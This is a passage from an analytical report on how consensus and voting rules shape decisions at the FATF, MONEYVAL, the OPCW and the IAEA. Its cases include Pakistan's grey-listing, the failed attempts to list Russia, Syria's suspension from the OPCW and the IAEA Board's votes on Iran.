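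The plenary must still adopt the report, because the final version belongs to the FATF, not the assessors. If the plenary does not adopt it, the assessors, the country and the secretariat prepare amendments. Members can then adopt the report subject to those amendments or, if the changes are significant, defer it to the next plenary. This protects reports less than the WTO's reversed default protects rulings in trade disputes. Because the FATF's plenary decides by consensus, a determined member might be able to delay a whole report even though it could not change any of the ratings.

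Reports go through a further check after they are adopted. Under FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2022), which set out common rules for the previous round, members of the FATF and the regional bodies had two weeks to report serious errors. A complaint could go forward only if at least two parties other than the assessed country raised the same concern. The review also covered reports by regional bodies, which could not publish them until it was complete. Neighbouring governments therefore could not agree to rate each other generously and publish the results without outside review.

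### Consensus without unanimity

MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's committee on money laundering, is the regional body for much of Europe, and most of its members are outside the FATF. MONEYVAL's *Revised Rules of procedure For the 6th round of mutual evaluations* (2026) are more explicit about what happens when members disagree.

| | FATF | MONEYVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a draft report | Needs consensus | Needs consensus, but not unanimity |
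| If members do not agree on a change | The assessors' text stands | The assessors' text stands, and members can have their dissent recorded |
| Adopting the report | The plenary adopts or defers it | The same, but the assessed member should not be able to delay it alone |
| Interpreting the standard | The FATF plenary decides | MONEYVAL follows FATF precedents |

MONEYVAL's chair decides whether there is consensus. The chair considers how many delegations spoke on each side, whether their arguments were reasonable and well supported, how the committee handled similar issues before, and the views of the assessors and scientific experts. If the report concerns the chair's own country, someone else presides.

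This is looser than usual UN practice, because a lone objector can be overruled without a vote. That makes obstruction harder but gives the chair a good deal of discretion. The members cannot use their own consensus to soften the standard for their region. They can ask the FATF to interpret an unclear rule, but the FATF's members decide the answer.

### Rules without a vote

The FATF avoids most possible vetoes by excluding most governments from its decisions. Around 160 jurisdictions apply rules that they cannot vote on. De Vido writes that informal financial bodies, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, have been effective "although lacking transparency and accountability". The same criticism applies to the FATF, because under its 2012 mandate it answered to the ministers of its member jurisdictions but not to those of non-members such as Senegal or Jamaica.

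The FATF has responded by giving outsiders more chances to speak. CFATF's *The Cayman Islands participates in first FATF Regional Bodies’ Guest Initiative* (2024), a notice from the Caribbean regional body, reports that in October 2024 the FATF opened a guest scheme for members of regional bodies with few or no FATF countries. The Cayman Islands and Senegal were the first guests. Kenya joined them in February 2025, and Jamaica and Nigeria took part from October 2025. Guests have their own seat and flag and can attend working groups and the FATF's open plenary sessions.

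Barbados, Namibia and Thailand began a one-year term in the FATF's guest initiative in October 2026. In The Tribune's *Barbados, Namibia, Thailand join FATF guest initiative*, the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, says that guests have given members a deeper understanding of the "challenges, risks and realities" in other countries. In June 2026, the FATF also launched a Global Strategy Group, in which its president consults the chairs of the regional bodies.

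These changes partly meet the Philippines' demand over Resolution 1540 that those who are bound should be heard, but they do not give anyone outside the membership a vote. At three guests a year, the guest scheme would also take more than 50 years to give each of the roughly 160 non-members a turn.

Another objection is that governments may comply only on paper. A government that had no part in writing a rule can pass the required law to avoid trouble with foreign banks, then make little use of it. Thomson reported in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had been rated low for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

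None of those countries is a member of the FATF, but their lack of a say is not the only possible reason for the figure. They are also very poor, and many have few trained investigators or bank supervisors, which a vote in the plenary would not supply. Members apply some rules weakly too, since the ministers' 2019 admission about company ownership covered their own countries. The FATF's main reply is that it measures results as well as laws, which is how this gap became visible. The 84 per cent figure suggests that application can fall far short of a strict rule even when evaluators check both. The FATF also says that it will adapt its support to poorer countries while keeping the same standards.

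### Would more members mean more vetoes?

If the FATF answered its critics by admitting many more countries, it could face vetoes it has so far avoided. Its membership has already more than doubled since 1989, and each new member gained the power to object. But there is no sign that the larger plenary stopped tightening the standard. Russia, China and India joined between 2003 and 2010, so all three were members when the FATF adopted its rules on virtual assets.

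The FATF has chosen its newcomers carefully. A candidate must undergo a mutual evaluation to see whether it meets the membership criteria, and the existing members must then agree to admit it. This resembles the gradual expansion that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. A government that has already done the work of meeting the rules has less reason to weaken them. The screening cannot guarantee good behavior later, as Russia's suspension shows.

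If the FATF admitted the other 160 or so jurisdictions without screening and gave them all a vote, its standard would be more likely to freeze than to be diluted, because the existing rules stay in force by default. A government without enough staff to apply the present rules would have a good reason to block stricter ones.

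## Can a few members block a grey-listing?

A few members can block a grey-listing because the FATF plenary adds a country to its public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring only by consensus. But they can't always keep blocking it. In February 2018 China, Turkey and the Gulf states stopped a proposal against Pakistan on a Tuesday, but the United States and its partners got it through by that Friday. Russia has had more powerful protectors, including China and India, and was still on neither FATF list in October 2026. The outcome also depends on whether a country enters the process through a poor evaluation or because another government nominates it.

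### From evaluation to listing

In a mutual evaluation, assessors rate a country on each of the FATF's 40 recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant, and on eleven outcomes, from high to low effectiveness. The FATF's 2022 procedures require the plenary to refer a country for review if its results meet any of four tests.

| Part of the evaluation | Results that trigger referral |
|---|---|
| All 40 recommendations | 15 or more rated non-compliant or only partially compliant |
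| Six core recommendations | 3 or more rated non-compliant or only partially compliant |
| Eleven outcomes | 9 or more rated low or moderate, including at least 2 rated low |
| Eleven outcomes | 6 or more rated low |

The six core recommendations cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.

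Assessors use discretion in awarding the ratings, which are then counted mechanically. Suppose they rate five outcomes low, three moderate and three substantial. The country narrowly avoids referral under both outcome tests, but lowering almost any single rating by one step would trigger one. Governments therefore have a strong reason to fight over individual ratings.

A referred country normally has a year to fix its main weaknesses. A regional group of experts then reviews its progress. The group draws up an action plan if it does not agree that the country has largely finished. Once the government has committed to the plan and the plenary has adopted it, the FATF puts the country on the grey list. To leave the list, the country must complete the plan, receive a visit from at least five members of the group and win the plenary's agreement.

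A country that refuses to commit or makes too little progress can end up on the blacklist, officially the list of high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action. The FATF asks governments to have their banks check business with these countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. After the October 2026 plenary, the blacklist consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The FATF called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

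Members also decide which cases get priority. The 2022 procedures gave priority to countries with financial assets of at least 5 billion dollars. For the new round of evaluations, the FATF raised the threshold to 10 billion but gave priority to its own members and most high-income countries whatever their size (FATF 2024). The least developed countries are exempt unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk. The FATF expected the changes to halve the number of listed countries with little administrative capacity. Elisa de Anda, then the FATF's president, told AML Intelligence that any member meeting the criteria would "automatically enter the process".

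Any delegation from the FATF or one of its regional bodies can bypass the numerical tests by nominating a country for review. The delegation must have direct knowledge of a problem such as a serious risk of terrorist financing or a persistent failure to help foreign investigators. The review goes ahead only if the plenary agrees.

### What an objection can stop

The default outcome differs by stage, so the same objection can protect a country at one stage and hurt it at another.

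| Decision | Result if members disagree |
|---|---|
| Referral after a poor evaluation | The procedures still require it if the results meet a test |
| Review after a nomination | No review |
| Changing a proposal that the regional group has agreed | The proposal stays as it is |
| Adding a country to either list | The country stays off |
| Removing a country from a list | The country stays on |

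Friendly governments therefore have their best chance of protecting a country when another government has nominated it, since they need only prevent agreement. After a poor evaluation, they cannot end the review by objecting. They may still be able to block the listing at the end, because FATF says the plenary makes every decision to list or delist a country by consensus. Once the country is on the grey list, a hostile government can use the same rule to keep it there.

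### Pakistan's week in Paris

Pakistan was on the grey list from 2012 to 2015. In November 2017 China stopped an attempt to put it back, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. In mid-January 2018 the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany tried again by nominating it. The Hindu reports that they accepted that Pakistan had laws against terrorist financing but said it was not applying them well enough. Their main concern was that Hafiz Saeed, the leader of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, could still hold rallies and raise money through two charities.

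Pakistan prepared for the meeting. On 9 February its president signed an ordinance extending the country's anti-terrorism law to groups on the UN's sanctions list, and the government took over some of the charities' dispensaries. It also announced that it would send troops to Saudi Arabia, which Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes as an effort to win the Gulf states' support at the FATF.

On Tuesday 20 February the proposal came before the International Co-operation Review Group, the committee that prepares listing decisions. China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia objected, and there was no consensus. Saudi Arabia was not yet a member itself, so its formal standing came through the Gulf Cooperation Council, which was a member. Pakistan's foreign minister, Khawaja Asif, announced on Twitter that Pakistan had won a three-month reprieve and thanked the "friends who helped".

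By Wednesday the Wall Street Journal had named the three friends, and the United States was pressing Saudi Arabia to change its position. According to The Hindu's sources, Germany lobbied the Gulf Cooperation Council and India spoke to Russia. ThePrint reports that the Americans also told the plenary that Asif's announcement showed Pakistan did not take the FATF's confidentiality rules seriously.

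China seems to have given its support as part of a deal. ThePrint says India's delegation promised to back a larger role for China in the FATF. The Hindu suggests more cautiously that China, which was about to take the vice-presidency, wanted to look responsible. A Chinese official, Xiangmin Liu, was president by October 2019, which is consistent with a deal but could also have happened without one.

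The United States got a second discussion on Thursday night. Dawn reports that China and Saudi Arabia stayed silent this time. The Hindu reports that on Friday 23 February the chair asked the plenary whether anyone objected to the nomination, and nobody did.

The plenary had accepted Pakistan's nomination for the grey list but had not yet listed the country. The FATF's public statement that day did not mention Pakistan, and a spokeswoman confirmed that it was not on the list. Some Pakistanis concluded that the Indian press had invented the story. The FATF added Pakistan to the list in June, after officials had negotiated an action plan.

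### Does it take three objectors?

FATF's written rules, in both the *Mandate* (2019) and the 2022 procedures, require consensus. The claim that FATF rules instead stop a listing if at least three members vote against it comes from ThePrint. The 2022 procedures do set a number for a smaller matter. If at least two delegations question an expert report on a country's progress, a working group has to discuss it.

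Press accounts of the final decision on Pakistan also disagree.

| Account | How members decided | Turkey's final position |
|---|---|---|
| The Hindu | By consensus, with no objection when the chair asked | No objection |
| ThePrint | Members withdrew all three objections | No objection |
| Dawn | In a "second vote" | Still opposed |
| Scroll.in | By 36 votes to 1 | One member opposed, unnamed |

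The Hindu's account fits the written rule best. The figure in Scroll.in's *Global watchdog puts Pakistan on terror financing watchlist* would require all 37 FATF members to have voted, including the two regional organisations. The journalist may have meant that everyone but Turkey agreed. Dawn inferred Turkey's opposition from a tweet in which Pakistan's interior minister thanked Turkey for standing with Pakistan "against all odds". He could equally have been thanking Turkey for its support on Tuesday.

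A threshold of three could still exist as an informal practice. If the FATF's presidents could overrule a lone objector, as MONEYVAL's chair can, a country would need several allies to block a decision, and diplomats might well tell reporters that the number was three. That would explain how the proposal could pass even if Turkey still objected. But this is a guess, since the reports establish only that three objections were enough to stop the proposal on Tuesday and that it went through after China and Saudi Arabia dropped theirs.

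Pakistan's case is good evidence that a determined majority can break up a small blocking group without changing the decision rule. Each objector had other interests that the United States, Germany or India could appeal to, and cared more about those interests than about Pakistan.

### The blacklist, Turkey and the Emirates

Pakistan's supporters were more useful in 2019, when China, Turkey and Malaysia reportedly helped keep it off the blacklist. Their task was easier than in 2018 because Pakistan was already on the grey list and would stay there if members disagreed. Members that wanted more reforms could accept that result. The same default prevented Pakistan's supporters from getting it off the grey list, where it stayed until October 2022. It is hard to say how much their support mattered, since other governments may also have thought that a blacklisting would go too far.

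The FATF grey-listed both Turkey and the United Arab Emirates despite their standing. Turkey, listed in October 2021, was a full member and had just spent several years defending Pakistan. The Emirates, listed in March 2022, had no seat of its own, but it belonged to the Gulf Cooperation Council and was a major financial centre.

Both had entered the process through evaluations. The plenary had discussed Turkey's in October 2019, and FATF (2019) records that members also considered Russia's at that meeting. Members defending either country would have had to dispute experts' published findings and could not simply accuse rival governments of a political nomination, as Pakistan had done. It is unclear whether either country seriously tried to stop its listing, so these cases do not show that members overcame a veto, but they are evidence against the idea that members list only weak outsiders.

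### How much does a listing hurt?

Researchers disagree about why governments try so hard to avoid the lists. The political scientist Julia Morse finds that governments comply because banks and investors punish listed states. Mark Nance and his co-authors find weaker market effects.

Pakistan's experience partly supports the sceptics. Dawn reported in 2018 that the earlier listing had not stopped the country from selling international bonds, borrowing from multilateral lenders, receiving remittances or trading. The main burden was extra paperwork for foreign banks that dealt with Pakistani ones. When news of the nomination reached Karachi, the stock exchange's main index fell by as much as 615 points during the day but closed down 261, or 0.6 per cent, Dawn reported that Friday. Investors evidently did not panic, though one day's trading amid contradictory rumours is thin evidence.

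According to the National Law Review, a grey-listing does not by itself oblige banks in the United States to apply stricter checks to every customer connected with the listed country. A bank may still decide that a small market is not worth the trouble, and such decisions could cause large losses for a poor country with few foreign banking partners.

Pakistan nevertheless changed its anti-terrorism law before the plenary met. Several governments argued in Paris that Pakistan had acted only because of pressure from the FATF, and that sparing it would remove the pressure just as it was working. If they were right, the threat of listing can produce new laws even when the listing itself does little damage. A study that compared capital flows just before and after a listing would miss this effect. It could also understate the capital outflow if investors had begun to leave months earlier, after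 the bad evaluation.

Comparing listed countries with unlisted ones creates the opposite problem, because weak financial controls might put off banks even without a list. A better comparison would be between countries just above and just below the referral thresholds, such as those with nine weak outcomes and those with eight. This would still be imperfect, since governments near a threshold have the most reason to bargain over their ratings.

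The dispute matters for the argument about vetoes. If most of the penalty comes from markets, members only have to agree on a list, and the costs follow without further decisions. That makes each listing more valuable to the FATF, but it also gives the country's trading partners more reason to block it.

### Russia's protectors

Ukraine first asked the FATF to blacklist Russia in April 2022, according to RBC-Ukraine. In February 2023 the FATF suspended Russia's membership, but its members have never agreed to put Russia on the black list or the grey list.

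| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The plenary declined to blacklist Russia |
| October 2023 | It declined again and kept the suspension |
| October 2024 | Several large members opposed Ukraine's proposal, and the plenary reportedly postponed it |
| December 2025 | The EU decided to put Russia on its own list of high-risk countries |
| June 2026 | The FATF kept the suspension but issued no separate statement on Russia |
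| October 2026 | Russia was still on neither FATF list |

Before the June 2023 meeting, Ukraine's Ministry of Finance complained of reports that Russia was threatening its commercial partners and demanding that they "vocally" oppose any listing. After the meeting, the ministry said it understood that consensus was difficult across such a broad membership. Ukraine had an obvious interest in blaming Russian threats, and some of those partners might have objected without them.

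The best-documented attempt came in October 2024. Artemchuk (2024), in *Global financial watchdog FATF once again refuses to include Russia*, cites a Reuters report that China, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Brazil opposed the proposal to include Russia. Members reportedly postponed it to gather more evidence. As with Pakistan, accounts differ on procedure. In Euromaidan Press' *Politico* (2024), Ukraine's economy ministry says members failed to reach consensus, while a Ukrainian presidential adviser says several countries voted against.

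Russia could not have blocked the proposal itself, because it was suspended. Its protectors were much harder to isolate than Pakistan's had been. India had helped to win China over in 2018, but now both were protecting Russia. Both traded heavily with Russia, so a blacklisting would have put pressure on their own banks. This may explain why the same plenary could suspend Russia but not list it. Russia's financial monitoring agency maintains that the suspension creates no duties or restrictions for financial institutions in Russia or abroad, according to *FATF*, a report by the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru. Members could therefore approve a suspension without giving up any business.

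This is non-enforcement only if Russia has broken the FATF's standard, and its protectors can dispute that it has. Russia's 2019 evaluation did not lead to a listing, and invading a neighbour is not a failure of financial controls. Ukraine has a stronger argument about Russia's dealings with countries already on the blacklist. Ukraine's finance ministry accuses Russia of trading arms and fuel with North Korea in breach of UN sanctions, and of linking its banking system to Iran's. The complaint falls within the FATF's rules, which allow a nomination when a country appears to pose a substantial risk of financing weapons proliferation. If the accusations are accurate, members have declined to hold Russia to a standard that they apply to weaker countries.

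Members may also be losing interest. OBOZ.UA's *Почему Россия выпала из поля зрения FATF* (2026), a Ukrainian report, notes that the June 2026 plenary published no separate statement about Russia, although such statements were regular from 2022 to 2024. It blames Ukraine's financial monitoring agency for failing to press the case. The lack of a listing in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of blocking than the refusal in 2024, when members had a proposal to oppose.

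European governments eventually acted without the FATF, much as the G7 had acted outside the Kimberley Process on Russian diamonds. According to RTVI's *Россию внесли в «черный список» ЕС по отмыванию денег*, the EU cited doubts about the independence of Russia's monitoring agency and gaps in information on company owners, and the listing took effect after the European Parliament and the member governments approved it. Censor.NET's *EU will add Russia to blacklist of countries with high risk* reports that banks in the EU must apply stricter checks to all transactions with Russian companies.

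The agency complained that the EU had prepared the decision without Russia's participation, and called it political. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, made that charge easier to believe by welcoming the listing as a way to push Russia into real negotiations. The measure binds only the EU's banks, and Russia's largest trading partners are among the governments that refused to support a listing by the FATF.

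## What happens when the chemical weapons and nuclear agencies outvote holdouts?

China and India could keep Russia off the FATF's lists because every listing needs consensus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also prefer consensus, but their members can vote when it fails. Majorities there have found governments in violation and given inspectors new tasks, over the objections of Russia, China and Iran. But they have not been able to make an outvoted government admit inspectors or accept a new duty. The votes also had drawbacks, although some of the defiance that followed them had begun earlier.

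### Two agencies and their voting rules

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the 1993 convention that bans chemical weapons. The 39 members of the Conference on Disarmament negotiated the convention, and 193 states now belong to it. Each has a vote in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, which elects a 41-member Executive Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that governments are not diverting it to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors judges whether governments are keeping their agreements.

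Under the chemical weapons convention, the Conference is to decide matters of substance by consensus "as far as possible". If members cannot agree, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours while seeking a compromise. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Procedural questions need only a simple majority, but the OPCW explains that a dispute over whether a question is substantive is treated as substantive. Sponsors therefore cannot easily avoid the two-thirds rule by calling their proposal procedural.

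The Executive Council has a higher threshold for matters of substance. It needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The IAEA's Board can make most decisions by a simple majority of those present and voting, including a finding that a state has broken its agreement. The statute requires a two-thirds majority only for the budget and any other category of question that the Board chooses. Governors try to reach consensus first, a custom they call the "spirit of Vienna", but any of them can ask for a vote.

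### Who used chemical weapons in Syria?

Until 2018, OPCW inspectors could establish that chemical weapons had been used in Syria but had no mandate to say who had used them. The Security Council had given that job to a joint investigation in 2015. The investigation held Syria's government responsible for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate later that year.

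The United Kingdom and 30 other countries then asked a special session of the Conference to give the task to the OPCW. Five opponents each proposed an amendment, and every amendment lost by at least 54 votes. The Conference adopted the decision on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Another 26 states abstained, according to *Non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament, 2018*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Russia, China, India, Iran and Syria were among those that voted against. India had also voted against all five amendments, so the opponents were not a single bloc.

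The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) gave the agency's staff the new task of identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It also let the director-general help any other member, on request, identify who had used chemical weapons on its territory. Under a consensus rule, Syria could have blocked both measures.

The new investigators reported in April 2020 that they had reasonable grounds to believe Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council put its response to a vote, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. The decision passed 29 to 3, one vote above the threshold, and gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made them. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference took away its right to vote and hold office in the organisation, which the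 OPCW had never done to a member before.

In December 2021 the Conference decided that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is not a legitimate law-enforcement use of toxic chemicals (The Trench, *OPCW*). Russia, China and Iran opposed the decision. The convention lets police use some toxic chemicals for purposes such as riot control, and several governments feared that others would use this exception to develop such sprays. Russian forces had pumped a drug of this kind into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The OPCW gained no inspection power from the decision, but members can now cite an agreed reading of the convention when they question another government's research.

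| Conference vote | For | Against | Abstained | Yes votes as share of votes cast | Yes votes as share including abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018: identify users of chemical weapons | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 62% |
| April 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% | 64% |
| December 2021: nervous-system chemicals | 85 | 10 | 33 | 89% | 66% |

All three decisions would have failed if abstentions had counted as votes against, the last of them by a single vote. The rule for counting abstentions therefore matters almost as much as the voting threshold. Many governments were unwilling to support these measures but did not want to defend Syria or Russia either, and the Conference's rule let them abstain without blocking the decisions.

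### Syria gets its vote back

Losing its vote did not make Syria comply with the convention, which still bound it. President Bashar al-Assad's government kept hiding part of its chemical weapons programme until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government invited inspectors in. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that they now have a permanent presence in the country and can visit suspected sites and interview witnesses.

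In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in Syria. Assad's government had originally declared 26 locations, and the agency has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, Eyon (2026) reports in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* for Syria's state news agency.

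The change of government explains this cooperation much better than the suspension does. Still, the earlier votes kept a record of who had used the weapons and gave the new government something to regain by cooperating.

### Six votes on Iran

In 2005 and 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which requires Iran to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it.

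| Board vote | For | Against | Abstained | Decision | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Found non-compliance | Threatened to restrict inspections and resume enrichment |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance again | Announced a new enrichment site |
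| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded an account of enriched uranium and access to bombed sites | Cancelled an inspection deal made in September |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated the demand | Condemned the vote and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Offered inspections only as part of a wider agreement |

Venezuela cast the only vote against in 2005, and Cuba and Syria joined it in 2006. Since 2025, Russia, China and one African member (first Burkina Faso, then Niger) have voted against. The June 2026 tally comes from Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (2026), and the September one from Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

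The Board would have struggled under the OPCW Executive Council's rule. Two-thirds of all 35 governors is 24, and only the February 2006 resolution got that many votes. Iran's diplomacy suggests that it understands how the Board counts votes. Before a vote in November 2024, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, phoned his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan to ask them to block the resolution, Iran International reported. Abstentions would have been little use to him, because under the Board's own rule they lower the number of votes the sponsors need.

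A Board majority can refer a case to the Security Council, but what happens there depends more on which states were in the majority than on its size. Russia and China abstained on Iran in September 2005 but voted to report it to the Council in February 2006, after the other permanent members had agreed that the Council would wait until March before acting. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. In September 2026 Russia and China voted against the report, and the Arms Control Association thinks Council action is unlikely because both have vetoes.

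### Where majority power stops

These votes involve three different powers, and holdouts have more protection against some than others.

| Power | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a state broke a rule | Two-thirds in the Conference or Council | Simple majority of the Board |
| Extending the agency's tasks | Two-thirds, as in June 2018 | Board majority, within existing agreements |
| Imposing a new duty on a state | Treaty amendment, which one negative vote can defeat | The state's own consent, or a Security Council decision |

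The Additional Protocol shows the boundary between extending an agency's tasks and imposing a new duty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly at sites they had been visiting. The IAEA's staff proposed stronger measures and separated those that existing agreements already allowed from those that needed new authority. In 1995 the Board endorsed the first group, which included swabbing surfaces for traces of uranium in places inspectors were entitled to visit.

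The other measures needed new legal authority because they required governments to report on more activities, such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing, and to open more places at short notice. The Board approved a model text in May 1997, but each state must accept its own protocol before these duties apply to it. About 140 states have done so. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not, and no majority vote in Vienna can force them to. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily but never ratified it, so it could stop in 2006 without breaking a ratified agreement.

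IAEA members can amend the agency's founding statute over a minority's objections. Under the amendment clause, reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), a change binds all members once two-thirds of those voting have approved it and two-thirds of all members have accepted it. But such an amendment does not change the separate inspection agreement that each country has signed.

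Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh, argued in *Explanation of Vote* (2018) that no provision of the convention supported the OPCW's 2018 decision. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) that the OPCW had no right to judge the findings of an investigation it had not created. The decision's sponsors relied on an article that lets the Conference decide any matter related to the convention and act to promote its purpose.

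The sponsors have the better case on Syria, since naming an attacker gives the agency's staff more to do without requiring other governments to report more or open sites to inspection. But on their reading, two-thirds of the members could do anything that promotes the convention's purpose, so the strict amendment procedure would protect very little. The 2021 decision comes closer to creating a new duty, because it rejected a broader reading of the law-enforcement exception even for governments that held that reading and voted against the decision.

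### Budgets, seats and legitimacy

An outvoted government has lost the veto it would have had under consensus, so it has reason to contest the result elsewhere. At the OPCW, the next contest was over the budget. In 2018 the Executive Council's vote on the following year's budget fell just short of two-thirds, according to CBW Events, which reports on chemical and biological weapons meetings. The Conference, where abstentions do not count, then passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. It included a 2.4 per cent increase, partly to pay for identifying attackers in Syria, according to a British minister's statement on the site Parallel Parliament (2018). Members also rejected an attempt by Russia, China, Iran and Syria to reverse the June decision.

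The opponents delayed the money but could not stop the agency from approving the spending. A government can still withhold its own contribution. RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, announced in November 2026 that the agency would freeze part of its work from 1 December because of unpaid dues. Unpaid dues alone are weak evidence of retaliation, because governments also pay late for domestic reasons.

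Russia has also lost influence in the OPCW by failing to win a seat on its Executive Council. In 2023 it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed for re-election. In November 2026 it received 46, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that countries with shared military interests now held more than a third of the seats. In TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*, he claims this bloc can change the convention "as it wishes".

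Tarabrin exaggerates. A third of the seats is enough to block a decision that needs 28 votes but far too few to pass one, and neither the Council nor a two-thirds majority of the Conference can amend the treaty. His complaint about representation is more reasonable. Russia once declared the world's largest chemical arsenal, and it now has no vote in the Council, which monitors the agency's work between Conference sessions. Its defeats since 2023 probably owe more to its invasion of Ukraine than to the disputes over Syria, so the votes on Syria may not have caused them.

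### Did the votes cause the defiance?

Iran is the hardest case for supporters of voting because it has often responded to resolutions by doing more of what they condemned. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* describes a pattern of expanding nuclear work or restricting inspections, but the dates do not support a single explanation.

Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005, a month before the IAEA Board voted, and broke the seals on enrichment equipment in January 2006, before the next vote. In both cases the Board was responding to Iran's defiance. But the February 2006 vote itself led Iran to stop applying the Additional Protocol, because Iran's parliament had already passed a law requiring the government to end voluntary cooperation if the Board reported the country to the Security Council. Inspectors could see less of Iran's programme as a result.

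Iran responded to the IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025 within hours by announcing a new enrichment site. The much larger loss came when Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel attacked the next day and the United States joined in later that month. Araghchi has asked whether the Board gave the attacks political cover, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. The resolution did not authorise force, but Iran can cite the timing against every later resolution.

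By June 2026 the IAEA could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was or how much remained. Before the attacks Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Iran's ambassador says safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible". The votes of 2025 and 2026 did not restore access, but access was already so limited that the votes could do little to reduce it.

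The best evidence that consensus might have worked better comes from 2003 to mid-2005, when the Board adopted its resolutions on Iran without a vote. Iran signed the Additional Protocol and suspended enrichment during that period. But it was also negotiating with France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and American troops had just invaded neighboring Iraq. The Board's restraint may have helped those talks, but it was only one of several influences on Iran.

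Syria gives less support to the idea that votes provoke defiance. Its forces had carried out chemical attacks in 2014 and 2015, and its government had concealed weapons from inspectors, before the Executive Council condemned it by vote in November 2016. The sarin attack of April 2017 came after that vote but continued an existing pattern. By 2018 a veto had ended the one investigation that could name the attackers. If the OPCW had also needed consensus, Syria would have kept its voting rights and the agency would have had no findings on Ltamenah to act on. There is little reason to think Syria would have cooperated more in return.

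### Leaving the treaty

A government that loses too many votes may leave. North Korea withdrew from the IAEA in June 1994, days after the Board suspended most technical aid to the country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* reports ten such proposals.

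Iran had not left the NPT by late November. Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of the parliament's security committee, said lawmakers would act quickly once the state decided to leave. The threat may be more useful to Iran than withdrawal itself. Leaving would end its legal duty to accept inspections, but it would also strengthen the case for further attacks and end the treaty's support for its civilian programme.

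No state has left the chemical weapons convention after losing a vote, not even Syria under Assad. Most governments value chemical weapons less than the option of building nuclear ones, and a state that walked out would look as if it wanted chemical weapons. The large diamond producers that might be outvoted under Smillie's voting plan could leave more easily, since they could sell their stones elsewhere.

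## Did General Assembly resolutions on AI weaken the language on frontier risks?

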